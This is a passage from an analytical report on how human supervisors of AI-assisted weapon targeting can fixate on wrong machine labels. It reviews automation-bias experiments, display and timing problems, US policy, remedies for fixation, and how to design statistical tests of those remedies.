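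People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice in an estimated 20 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong. These figures do not measure error, because people were right to change a wrong answer when the advice was correct.

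Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier experiment who had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice in the easier rounds (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |
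| Changed answer when the adviser, human or AI, had "extensive testing and training" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public, and paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. Their training may be the reason, but they also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar, and were better at recognising the aircraft. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

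Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make undue distrust a bigger problem than undue trust. That figure is probably too high. They describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their count for the public, 1,592, is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 per cent ≈ 1,580). If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer, people who sensibly kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

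Neither experiment measured revision over time. For each aircraft, participants received one piece of advice and had one chance to change their answer, and no further evidence arrived. They also judged the aircraft before they saw the advice, whereas a supervisor may see the machine's label first. The Basel trial is closer to that situation because medical students heard a wrong diagnosis before they questioned the patient, and the wrong diagnosis did far more harm there.

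People find a machine's labels more persuasive when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A supervisor whose machine has been right for months has a sensible reason to accept its next label, so she may be less prepared for its mistakes as they become rarer.

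The evidence supports the view that a machine's label can displace a person's own correct judgement. These experiments do not show whether the person would keep the label as contrary cues arrived.

### Merged sensors and swapped tracks

Targeting software could hide evidence when it combines data from several sensors. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

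Suppose a radar reading favours a launcher over a lorry by 20 to 1, while a heat camera favours a lorry by 4 to 1. If a launcher and a lorry were equally likely beforehand and the software multiplies the odds, the launcher leads by 5 to 1 and the screen shows "launcher, 83 per cent". Two sensors that each favoured a launcher by a little over 2 to 1 would produce the same figure. The supervisor cannot tell from it whether the readings weakly agree or strongly conflict, although a conflict suggests that one sensor is faulty, deceived or pointing at something else. Showing her each sensor's reading separately would reveal the conflict but give her more signals to sort through.

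Software must also decide which moving object each new reading belongs to, and it keeps a record of each object, called a track. If two vehicles pass under a bridge together, the software may add the second vehicle's readings to the first vehicle's track. The first vehicle's label and suspicious history then follow the wrong vehicle, and the supervisor sees an unbroken line even though the vehicle's identity is uncertain.

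The possible mix-up over track numbers on the Vincennes is only a partial precedent, because it would have come from people using an old number, not from software joining two tracks.

Masking therefore probably carries over, with software taking the place of the second fault. No one knows how often this happens in service or how long it delays supervisors.

### An abort that may not have happened

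Like the relief valve's panel light at Three Mile Island, a targeting display could lead people to mistake a command for its result. When a supervisor cancels an attack, the display might show "aborted" once her console has sent the order, once the weapon has acknowledged it or once the weapon has turned away. If an enemy jams the radio link, the console can send an order that never arrives. The display might also show the target she approved while the weapon's sensor has settled on a different object, or keep moving the weapon's symbol along the planned route after the link has failed.

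The claim that this condition carries over is a fairly safe inference, because the mistake depends on where a display gets its signal, and that problem can arise in any remotely controlled equipment. An assessor would have to examine the particular weapon to learn whether it has a display with this problem.

The mistake could be harder to recover from than in a plant. At Three Mile Island, the hot pipe gave the crew nearly two hours of evidence that contradicted the indicator light. A supervisor who believes she has stopped an attack will probably turn to something else, and she may see no further sign of her mistake until the weapon explodes.

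### Several engagements at once

Someone supervising several weapons could lock up as the volunteers in the fire-fighting task did, and keep studying one doubtful label while other engagements proceed. This is an inference, because those volunteers were not judging targets.

The harm depends on the supervisor's role. Suppose the system selects a new target every 20 seconds and she needs 30 seconds to check each one. After ten minutes it has selected 30 and she has checked 20. With a human in the loop, the other ten attacks are waiting for her approval, so no unchecked attack has gone ahead. Some targets may escape, and the delay could be fatal if one of them is an incoming missile. With a human on the loop, the weapons may already have carried out all ten attacks.

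Under American doctrine, people are expected to move from approving attacks to monitoring them. Targeting principles approved in April 2026 describe future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The principles also state that AI is expected to increase the tempo of operations. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

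A post like this may also have long quiet spells. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She noted that requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Several urgent engagements could therefore begin when the supervisor is no longer watching properly.

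### How much time is enough

The supervisor needs time to use a cue after it appears. For a weapon already on its way, measured from launch,

latest useful cue = flight time − abort margin − response time.

The abort margin is how long before impact the abort order must arrive, and the response time is how long she needs to notice a contrary cue, judge it and send the order. Suppose these are 15 and 30 seconds. A cue could then change the outcome only if it appeared at least 45 seconds before impact. On a ten-minute flight, that means any time in the first nine and a quarter minutes. On a 90-second flight, it means the first 45 seconds. On a 40-second flight, any cue that appears after launch is too late. If the video reaches her five seconds late, she has five seconds less on each of the two longer flights.

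In the invented garden-path example, a careful operator needed five contrary cues, 30 seconds apart, before she favored the right answer. On the 90-second flight, she would get only one of those cues in time.

Fixation can therefore occur during surveillance that lasts for hours, as it probably did in Kabul, and in attacks that leave only minutes to reconsider. It cannot occur if the supervisor has no real chance to revise her judgement. If she accepts a false label and the weapon strikes ten seconds later, she may have shown automation bias, or she may have done all that her role allowed. The causes then lie in the software, the rules of engagement or the decision to activate the weapon in that place, and training her to keep an open mind would not have prevented the strike.

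Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial processes. She argued that a process that can fail within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Her rule is hard to apply to air defence, where holding fire against a real missile can also kill people.

She also pointed out that when a computer decides faster than an operator and takes more into account, the operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and a false label on a plausible target usually will.

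### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), in effect since 25 January 2023, requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It also permits autonomous weapons that don't give operators this ability, generally after a review by senior officials.

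Other clauses require the interface to be understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This should discourage displays that show an abort as completed when it has only been ordered. However, a system could report its own status accurately without showing that its sensors disagree about the target. To stop an attack, the supervisor needs both a working abort control and a cue to use it.

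The policy may change soon. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest version. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and requires a review every year. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and no replacement appears to have been made public since. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for appropriate human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

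### What a wrong strike reveals

When Rudolph's residents treated the wrong condition, the patient's failure to improve gave them a reason to reconsider. An explosion shows operators that the missile worked, but it gives them much less evidence about whether the target was labelled correctly, because a missile can destroy a lorry as easily as a launcher. Wreckage, survivors or reports of a missing aircraft may reveal the error later, but by then nobody can undo the strike.

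Feedback can mislead civil operators too, as it did at Kegworth. But those pilots had the rest of the flight to reconsider, and a pilot can restore power to an engine after throttling it back.

A strike can even strengthen a false belief, as when officials believed the Kabul missile had set off explosives in the car. This could also affect later decisions. Suppose the software that labels vehicles as launchers also assesses the strikes, and records ten launchers destroyed. Its supervisors may take this as proof of its accuracy, although nothing independent has confirmed the labels. An assessor should therefore find out whether anyone checks what the weapon hit without relying on the original label.

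### When an opponent chooses the cues

In war, an opponent may deliberately mislead the supervisor, whereas a stuck valve can mislead a crew only by accident. The opponent may build dummy launchers, disguise real ones as lorries or feed false data to the sensors, and may do so when the supervisor is busiest.

A hospital experiment gives some idea of how people respond when someone falsifies their instruments. In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021), 20 intensive care nurses worked a simulated night shift. Each nurse looked after three patients, played by actors, and believed the study was about improving workflows. A simulated attacker made the monitors show dangerously low blood pressure for one patient after another, and finally for all six on the ward, although the three in the nurse's care seemed well.

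No nurse rejected the readings during the earlier alarms, which lasted about four minutes in total. Once all six monitors were sounding, 12 of the nurses stopped trusting the readings. The other eight did not clearly reject them, even though a colleague who was in on the experiment hinted strongly to each of them that the monitoring system might be wrong. Four of these eight stopped acting because they were uncertain and frustrated, and the other four continued treatment that would have harmed real patients.

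The false readings did not respond to treatment, because the attacker had no access to the patients' real blood pressure. A nurse who trusted the monitor could have taken this as a reason to give more of the drug. Only five of the 20 measured a patient's blood pressure by hand. One of those five found that the result did not match the monitor, but gave up looking for an explanation and never rejected the readings.

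Unlike the aircraft experiments, this one followed people as contrary evidence accumulated, so it is better evidence that false data from a machine can keep a false belief in place. But with only 20 nurses in the study, the true share who would fail could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent.

The hospital attack is also a limited parallel to targeting. The nurses could talk to the patient, use the manual cuff or listen to their colleague, and the attacker controlled none of these. A supervisor far from the target may have only sensors that the opponent is trying to deceive. The attack was crude, since six patients are unlikely to collapse together. An attacker who falsified one monitor by a believable amount might have deceived more of the nurses.

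Knowing about deception can make a supervisor slower to revise a judgement that someone is hostile. Suppose every innocent driver stops at a certain market but only one attacker in ten does, so that a stop favours innocence by 10 to 1. If half of all attackers imitate innocent drivers perfectly, 55 per cent of attackers stop there, and a stop favours innocence by less than 2 to 1. A supervisor is right to discount the stop if attackers really do this, but if they don't, the same reasoning lets her dismiss almost any sign of innocence as a disguise.

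### Whether machines would do better

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons need not share the human weakness of "scenario fulfillment", the distortion of evidence to fit an expected scenario. He gives the Vincennes as an example. A machine feels no stress, and its designers could make it give the tenth reading the same weight as the first.

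The military incidents give him some support, because the Vincennes's Aegis system tracked the airliner's climb correctly and the Patriot's computer would probably have dropped its false label in time.

The Vincennes case is weaker support than it may appear. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification, but according to Fogarty, operators supplied the identification. An accurate altitude does not show that an aircraft is an airliner, so nobody knows whether a machine in full control would have held its fire.

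The reply to Arkin is that a machine can persist in an error without feeling stress. Suppose a classifier, the software that assigns the labels, mistakes a drainpipe on a lorry's roof for a launch rail, and each video frame favours a launcher by 2 to 1. If the software treats ten frames as independent evidence, it multiplies their odds and reaches 1,024 to 1. But all ten frames show the same drainpipe, so the odds should hardly have moved after the first. A supervisor who sees the confidence figure climb to 99.9 per cent may reasonably conclude that the machine has been checking its work, and so persist in the error too. The software would make the same mistake about other lorries carrying drainpipes.

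Designers could reduce the problem by making the software treat similar frames as one piece of evidence, or withdraw a label when the evidence weakens. Arkin's argument concerns what designers could build, and does not show that any particular weapon revises its labels well. An assessor could test this by running the weapon's software through a garden-path scenario, recording when it drops the wrong label, and then repeating the scenario with a supervisor present. If the supervisor changes her mind only when the software changes the label, she offers no protection against the errors the software never corrects.

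## Choosing and testing measures that help supervisors revise

Designers of training and alarm systems usually try to prevent fixation, but a supervisor who is already fixated needs something that will free her within minutes. Machteld Van der Vlugt and Peter Wieringa draw this distinction in *Is Overcoming of Fixation Possible?*, a short theoretical paper in Johnson (2002), *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*. They point out that an alarm announces a problem in the machine, while nothing announces that the operator has become fixated. (The paper's table of fixation patterns swaps the descriptions of "everything but that" and "this and nothing else".)

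Van der Vlugt and Wieringa's proposal draws on the psychologist Paul Watzlawick's theory of human communication. A fixated person's actions make sense to him, but he does not realise their effect. Anyone who wants to change his mind should therefore start by finding out how he sees the situation. In the reactor example, a colleague could ask the operator what she expected the standby pump to do to the flow, instead of telling her she is wrong. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa did no experiment, and they acknowledge that interventions between people normally take days to years, far longer than an operator has.

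### Bringing in another person

According to Woods and colleagues, the evidence on successful and failed revisions shows that breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh view. This is good evidence that newcomers help, but it probably overstates how much. Newcomers tend to arrive late, when more contrary cues have accumulated, so the extra cues may explain some of their success.

A newcomer could adopt a wrong diagnosis from the crew, as many of the medical students in Basel did after hearing one from a patient. It is safer to show her the readings before telling her the crew's diagnosis. The measure requires another qualified person nearby, with a few minutes to learn the situation, so it cannot help with a decision that must be made within a minute.

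Woods and colleagues also suggest appointing a critic to challenge the team's assessment, which they say may help in principle, though they report no trial. Their account of Apollo 13, the 1970 Moon mission crippled by an explosion, gives an example of useful criticism, although nobody had been appointed as a critic. Controllers wanted to close a valve that would permanently shut down a second of the spacecraft's three fuel cells. Glynn Lunney, the flight director, had been on shift for ten minutes. He asked whether the falling oxygen pressure might be levelling out. A controller replied that the fall had slowed, but that this was expected with less pressure left. Lunney asked again whether the controller was sure, and agreed after the controller had checked with his support team.

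Lunney later called this "stalling", fairly, since the questions took time. They were still worth asking because the action was irreversible and the answers could have changed it. A critic who objects to everything is less useful, because the team learns nothing from another objection.

Alternatively, team members can assess the situation separately before discussing it. This preserves disagreements that might disappear if the most senior person spoke first. It takes more staff time, and the team needs a rule for what to do when the assessments differ.

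### Displays that show what is happening

Woods and colleagues say that poor feedback about the process, especially about whether it is meeting its goals, often contributes to fixation. They therefore suggest new displays, which nuclear researchers tried after Three Mile Island. Displaying a valve's actual position would correct one false belief, but displaying progress towards a goal can help even when nobody knows which component has failed. If the display shows that the reactor in the example produces 10 units of heat a minute and the cooling water removes only 7, the operator can see that her remedy is inadequate, whatever she believes about the pump.

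This is probably the safest measure to adopt first, because it does not depend on anyone suspecting a fixation. But it needs sensors that measure the right thing, and a faulty sensor could create a new garden path. Every added display also competes for attention.

### An electronic aid that left the diagnosis alone

Checklists help people remember what to do, but they may do little for someone with the wrong diagnosis. *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid* (St.Pierre, Luetcke and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 anaesthetic teams in Germany. Shortly after a simulated caesarean birth, the patient developed chest pain and shortness of breath, and the monitor showed signs of a heart attack. Ten teams had an electronic aid with instructions for 36 emergencies, which they were to open after making a diagnosis.

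The researchers chose typical symptoms so that teams would recognise the heart attack, but two teams in the aid group diagnosed an amniotic fluid embolism, a rare complication in which fluid from around the baby enters the mother's blood. They focused on the breathlessness and low oxygen, and kept their diagnosis despite the heart tracing and high blood pressure. Video showed them consistently looking for information that supported it. Neither team took any of the critical steps for a heart attack.

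St.Pierre and colleagues excluded both teams, as planned, because they were studying treatment after a correct diagnosis. The other eight teams completed or considered 67 of 72 recommended tasks (93 per cent), compared with 62 of 90 (69 per cent) for the ten teams without the aid. If the two excluded teams count as having done none of their nine tasks each, the aid group's score falls to 67 of 90 (74 per cent) and most of its advantage disappears.

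The aid probably did not cause the two misdiagnoses. Teams were supposed to open it only after making a diagnosis, and the difference between two errors in ten and none in ten could easily be due to chance. But an aid that begins with the diagnosis has the same weakness as the procedures that the nuclear industry replaced with symptom-based ones.

Six of the eight teams with the aid considered whether the patient's spinal anaesthetic made a blood-thinning drug dangerous, and none of the ten without it did. This suggests that people can respond to a prompt to look for problems with their plan. A better aid could therefore begin with the symptoms, list several possible causes and give a finding that would rule out each one. It would help only if people used it, and St.Pierre and colleagues cite surveys in which more than 80 per cent of anaesthetists said they would use an aid, but as few as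 7 per cent used one that was available.

### Briefly removing what holds attention

Adding alarms may not help someone who has stopped noticing them. Dehais and colleagues cite Air France flight 447, whose co-pilot kept the aircraft climbing steeply through more than 70 audible stall warnings. French researchers have instead tried removing the display a person is concentrating on and putting a message in its place.

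In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron tested this measure on pilots in a flight simulator in December 2002. Fog made it unsafe to land at the destination, so the pilots should have returned to the airport they had left. None of the seven pilots who flew without the measure turned back. Four crashed, and three landed through a lucky gap in the fog. For 12 others, an experimenter blanked the instrument they were using to find the airport, showed a short warning there and then displayed an instruction to fly back. Nine of the 12 turned back.

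Timing and wording both seemed to matter. One pilot had circled five times before the experimenter intervened; he noticed nothing and crashed. An early version of the message read "Don't land", which pilots took for a software bug. They responded at once to a message with directions on where to go. The pilots' experience ranged from 5 to 3,500 flying hours, so the two groups may not have been well matched.

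A later experiment assigned participants to groups at random and used a task closer to targeting. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, had 23 French defence staff steer a robot up to a target and read the words painted on it. During the task, the robot ran low on battery and began to drive itself home, as the participants had learned it would. The screen showed an orange battery symbol, a flashing mode change and the words "Back to base". Eight of the 12 people in the control group noticed none of this and kept trying to read the target.

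For the other 11, the video disappeared for one second, and an explanation replaced it for three. The video then returned with the explanation on top for another three seconds. All 11 understood what had happened, and ten let the robot go home. The eleventh carried on deliberately, believing the battery would last. In their review, Dehais and colleagues expect the method to fail with people who persist knowingly.

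The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the measure combined three changes: it removed the video, put an explanation where people were looking and stopped the robot for a few seconds. A group that received only the explanation would show whether removing the video was necessary. In both experiments, somebody already knew what the participant ought to do. In real operations, software would have to work that out, and if it got the answer wrong, it would draw the operator's attention away from the right one.

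Removing a display also hides whatever it would have shown. Dehais and colleagues recommend removal only when a change of strategy is imperative. A gentler version is a brief orange-red flash across the whole screen, which leaves the data visible. In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) found a detection rate of 91.7 per cent among the half of participants who understood the flash without an explanation. That group may have been more alert, so the figure can't be used to predict how well the flash would work for everyone.

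### Practising on misleading scenarios

Operators can also practise recovering from a wrong assessment. In Johnson's conference volume, Neelam Naikar and Alyson Saunders describe an exercise from the Australian military. An instructor flying as navigator in a strike aircraft deliberately selects the wrong weapons mode to see whether the pilot notices. If the pilot doesn't, the instructor tells him, and they usually correct the error before the attack. Naikar and Saunders would leave the error in place, so the pilot has more chances to recognise its signs and practise dealing with the consequences. They call the first applications of their approach encouraging but do not report a controlled trial.

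*Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues, 1994) reviewed 19 training techniques and identified features of effective ones. Two seem especially useful here: trainers have a model of how an expert would perform the task, and trainees use it to judge their own performance or someone else's. After a garden-path scenario, trainees could mark on a recording when an expert would have dropped the first diagnosis, then compare that with when they dropped it themselves.

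Dehais and colleagues note that trainers cannot anticipate every misleading situation. People may also learn the scenarios instead of the skill. Such training may also encourage vagabonding, so at least some exercises should reward people for keeping a correct first diagnosis.

### How an AI should present its diagnosis

AI software can now suggest a diagnosis to control room operators, which may help them or start a fixation. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared groups in a simulated control room. The group with AI decision support was more accurate in one scenario, and faster in two, than a group with only prioritised alarms and digital procedures. Good average results do not show how operators would cope with wrong advice.

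The simplest design gives one answer. *AutoGraph* (2025) describes a system for nuclear control rooms that uses signals from a diagnosis module to retrieve the matching procedure. It reports that the module identified the initial fault with 100 per cent accuracy. One answer would be enough if that accuracy held in service, but Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, warn that such models can behave unpredictably in situations missing from their training data. Faulty instruments and differences between a simulator and the real plant can also mislead them. A garden-path scenario may well contain one of these problems.

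Cho and Lee's interface shows the leading diagnosis in a yellow panel, which the operator has to select to see the other candidates and the software's confidence in each. An operator who agrees with the leading diagnosis has little reason to look. Showing the alternatives all the time would help someone who had not thought of the right one, but it could also encourage a vagabonding operator to jump between them.

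The interface comes closest to showing evidence against its diagnosis in a table of entry conditions, the signs that should be present before an operator opens a given procedure. The table marks each condition true or false, and a "false" is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. However, the conditions are for checking whether a procedure applies, and they will not always distinguish the leading diagnosis from the closest alternative.

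For the water-cooled reactor, suppose the software blames the pump because the flow is low. A more useful display might look like this:

| | If the pump is failing | If a valve beyond it has stuck | Reading now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Low | Low | Low |
| Pressure at the pump outlet | Low | High | High |

The low flow fits both faults, so only the pressure helps the operator choose between them. She can check the pressure without understanding how the software works. Woods and colleagues ask how much contrary evidence justifies overruling a machine's advice, and this check gives her part of an answer.

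A written explanation would be less reliable. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) found that explanations a language model wrote for an energy grid could be well formed but wrong. The study included no operators, so it cannot show how many would have believed the wrong ones.

Software can also withhold an answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared this approach with ordinary AI advice to clinicians. Withholding uncertain answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, cases in which clinicians miss a condition that is present.

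On balance, the best candidate is a display that shows, without a click, the leading diagnosis, its strongest rival and the reading that best distinguishes them. This judgement is based on how fixation works and needs testing. Cho and Lee plan to evaluate their interface with operators on a plant simulator but have not yet done so.

### Versions for targeting

Each measure has a plausible counterpart at a targeting post.

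| Measure | Version for targeting | Main weakness there |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh view and separate assessments | A second reviewer judges the sensor data without seeing the first label | Both reviewers may see the same misleading image |
| Assigned critic | Someone has to say what the supervisor would see if the object were civilian | There may be no time to answer |
| Display of actual state | The screen shows separately that an abort was sent, that the weapon acknowledged it and that the weapon turned away | A jammed link cuts off the last two |
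| Checklist | The supervisor checks for findings that would rule out the label | She may tick the boxes without looking |
| Evidence alert | The software warns her when the evidence for an approved label weakens | It stays silent if the software misreads the evidence |
| Removing a display | The video of one engagement disappears briefly when another is more urgent | It may hide a contrary cue |
| Expiring approval | The approval lapses unless she renews it | She may renew it out of habit |
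| Misleading scenarios | Supervisors practise on objects that the software has labelled wrongly | They may start to distrust correct labels |

The robot experiment is the closest evidence, but its participants were not approving attacks, and their mistake concerned a battery. Support for the other measures comes from different kinds of work or from reasoning about how fixation develops. An assessor should treat all the measures as untested in autonomous targeting unless a supplier can produce a relevant trial.

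The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the software wrongly labels 100 lorries as launchers, and the first reviewer accepts ten of those labels. A second reviewer who works independently and is equally careful would accept one of the ten. If she knows that a colleague has approved them, she might accept five. However, careful reviewers also reject correct labels. If each independently rejects 10 per cent of them and an attack needs both approvals, 19 of every 100 real launchers will escape. And if one reviewer mistakes a drainpipe on a lorry's roof for part of a launcher, the other probably will too, so the second should have a different camera angle or sensor where possible.

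Alerts would be most useful when the evidence for a label weakens gradually. Suppose a supervisor approves a label when the odds favour a launcher by 20 to 1. Three cues then arrive, each favouring a lorry by 2 to 1. None looks decisive, but together they cut the odds to 2.5 to 1. An alert set for odds of 5 to 1 would sound at the second cue. A lower threshold would warn her later, while a higher one would produce more false alarms. She might also come to treat the absence of an alert as confirmation, which would be a mistake whenever the software has misread the cues.

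If approvals expire, the supervisor has to look again even when nothing has caught her attention. In Just Security's example of the tank formation, a rule that approvals lapse ten minutes after the last sighting would have required a new look before launch. The rule works only if the weapon holds fire or turns away when an approval lapses, which gives an opponent a reason to jam the link and prevent renewals. It suits slow attacks on targets that may move or change better than defence against missiles, where a lapse could be fatal.

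### Setting up the test

To find out whether a measure works at a particular post, the assessor needs scenarios in which the first label is wrong, mixed with others in which it is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a useful model, an experiment in which 100 people solved puzzles, most of them with some form of AI support. Every form of support gave six correct and four incorrect predictions, and the researchers separately measured how often people agreed with the correct ones and recovered from the incorrect ones. A targeting test should have a smaller share of wrong labels, because supervisors who expect four errors in ten will be unusually suspicious.

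The scenarios with correct labels also need some contrary cues, such as a real launcher stopping at a civilian fuel station. Otherwise supervisors could pass the test by dropping the label whenever anything odd happened.

Before the test runs, experienced operators should agree on the first cue that contradicts the label in each scenario where the label is wrong, and on the latest moment at which a revision could still stop the attack. Timing starts when the cue appears on the supervisor's screen. The assessor records when she first expresses doubt and when she holds or aborts the attack. Holding fire in time counts as a success even if she never identifies the object.

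Runs in which the supervisor never revises her assessment must stay in the results. If an assessor averages only the successful revision times, a measure that leads half the supervisors to revise in 20 seconds will look better than one that leads all of them to revise in 30. Reporting the share who revised in time, along with their times, is clearer.

The rate of wrongly abandoned correct labels matters just as much. Suppose the same supervisors work with and without an evidence alert, on different but equally hard scenarios, with these invented results:

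| | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels corrected in time | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct labels wrongly abandoned | 2 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Wrong labels left standing per 1,000 labels in service, if 50 are wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Correct labels abandoned per 1,000 labels in service | About 48 | 285 |

The alert prevents 15 wrongful attacks but loses nearly 240 genuine targets. Commanders might accept that for lorries on a road, but not for incoming missiles. If the assessor had tested only wrong labels, the alert would have looked like a clear success.

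### How many runs are enough

Even a perfect score in a small test gives limited reassurance. If supervisors fail to revise in a fraction *f* of runs, and the runs are independent,

chance of no failures in *n* runs = (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate were 9.5 per cent, 30 runs would produce no failures 5 per cent of the time. So after 30 runs without a failure, an assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 9.5 per cent. Ruling out lower rates takes many more runs.

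| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (one-sided 95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Only runs with a wrong first label count towards these totals. The runs must also be independent. Ten runs by one person are not, because someone who revises well once will probably do so again. If three supervisors do ten runs each, with a moderate correlation of 0.3 between runs by the same person, the 30 runs provide about as much information as eight independent ones. A failure rate of about 31 per cent would then remain plausible. Thirty supervisors with one wrong-label run each would give a much better test, but few posts have that many supervisors.
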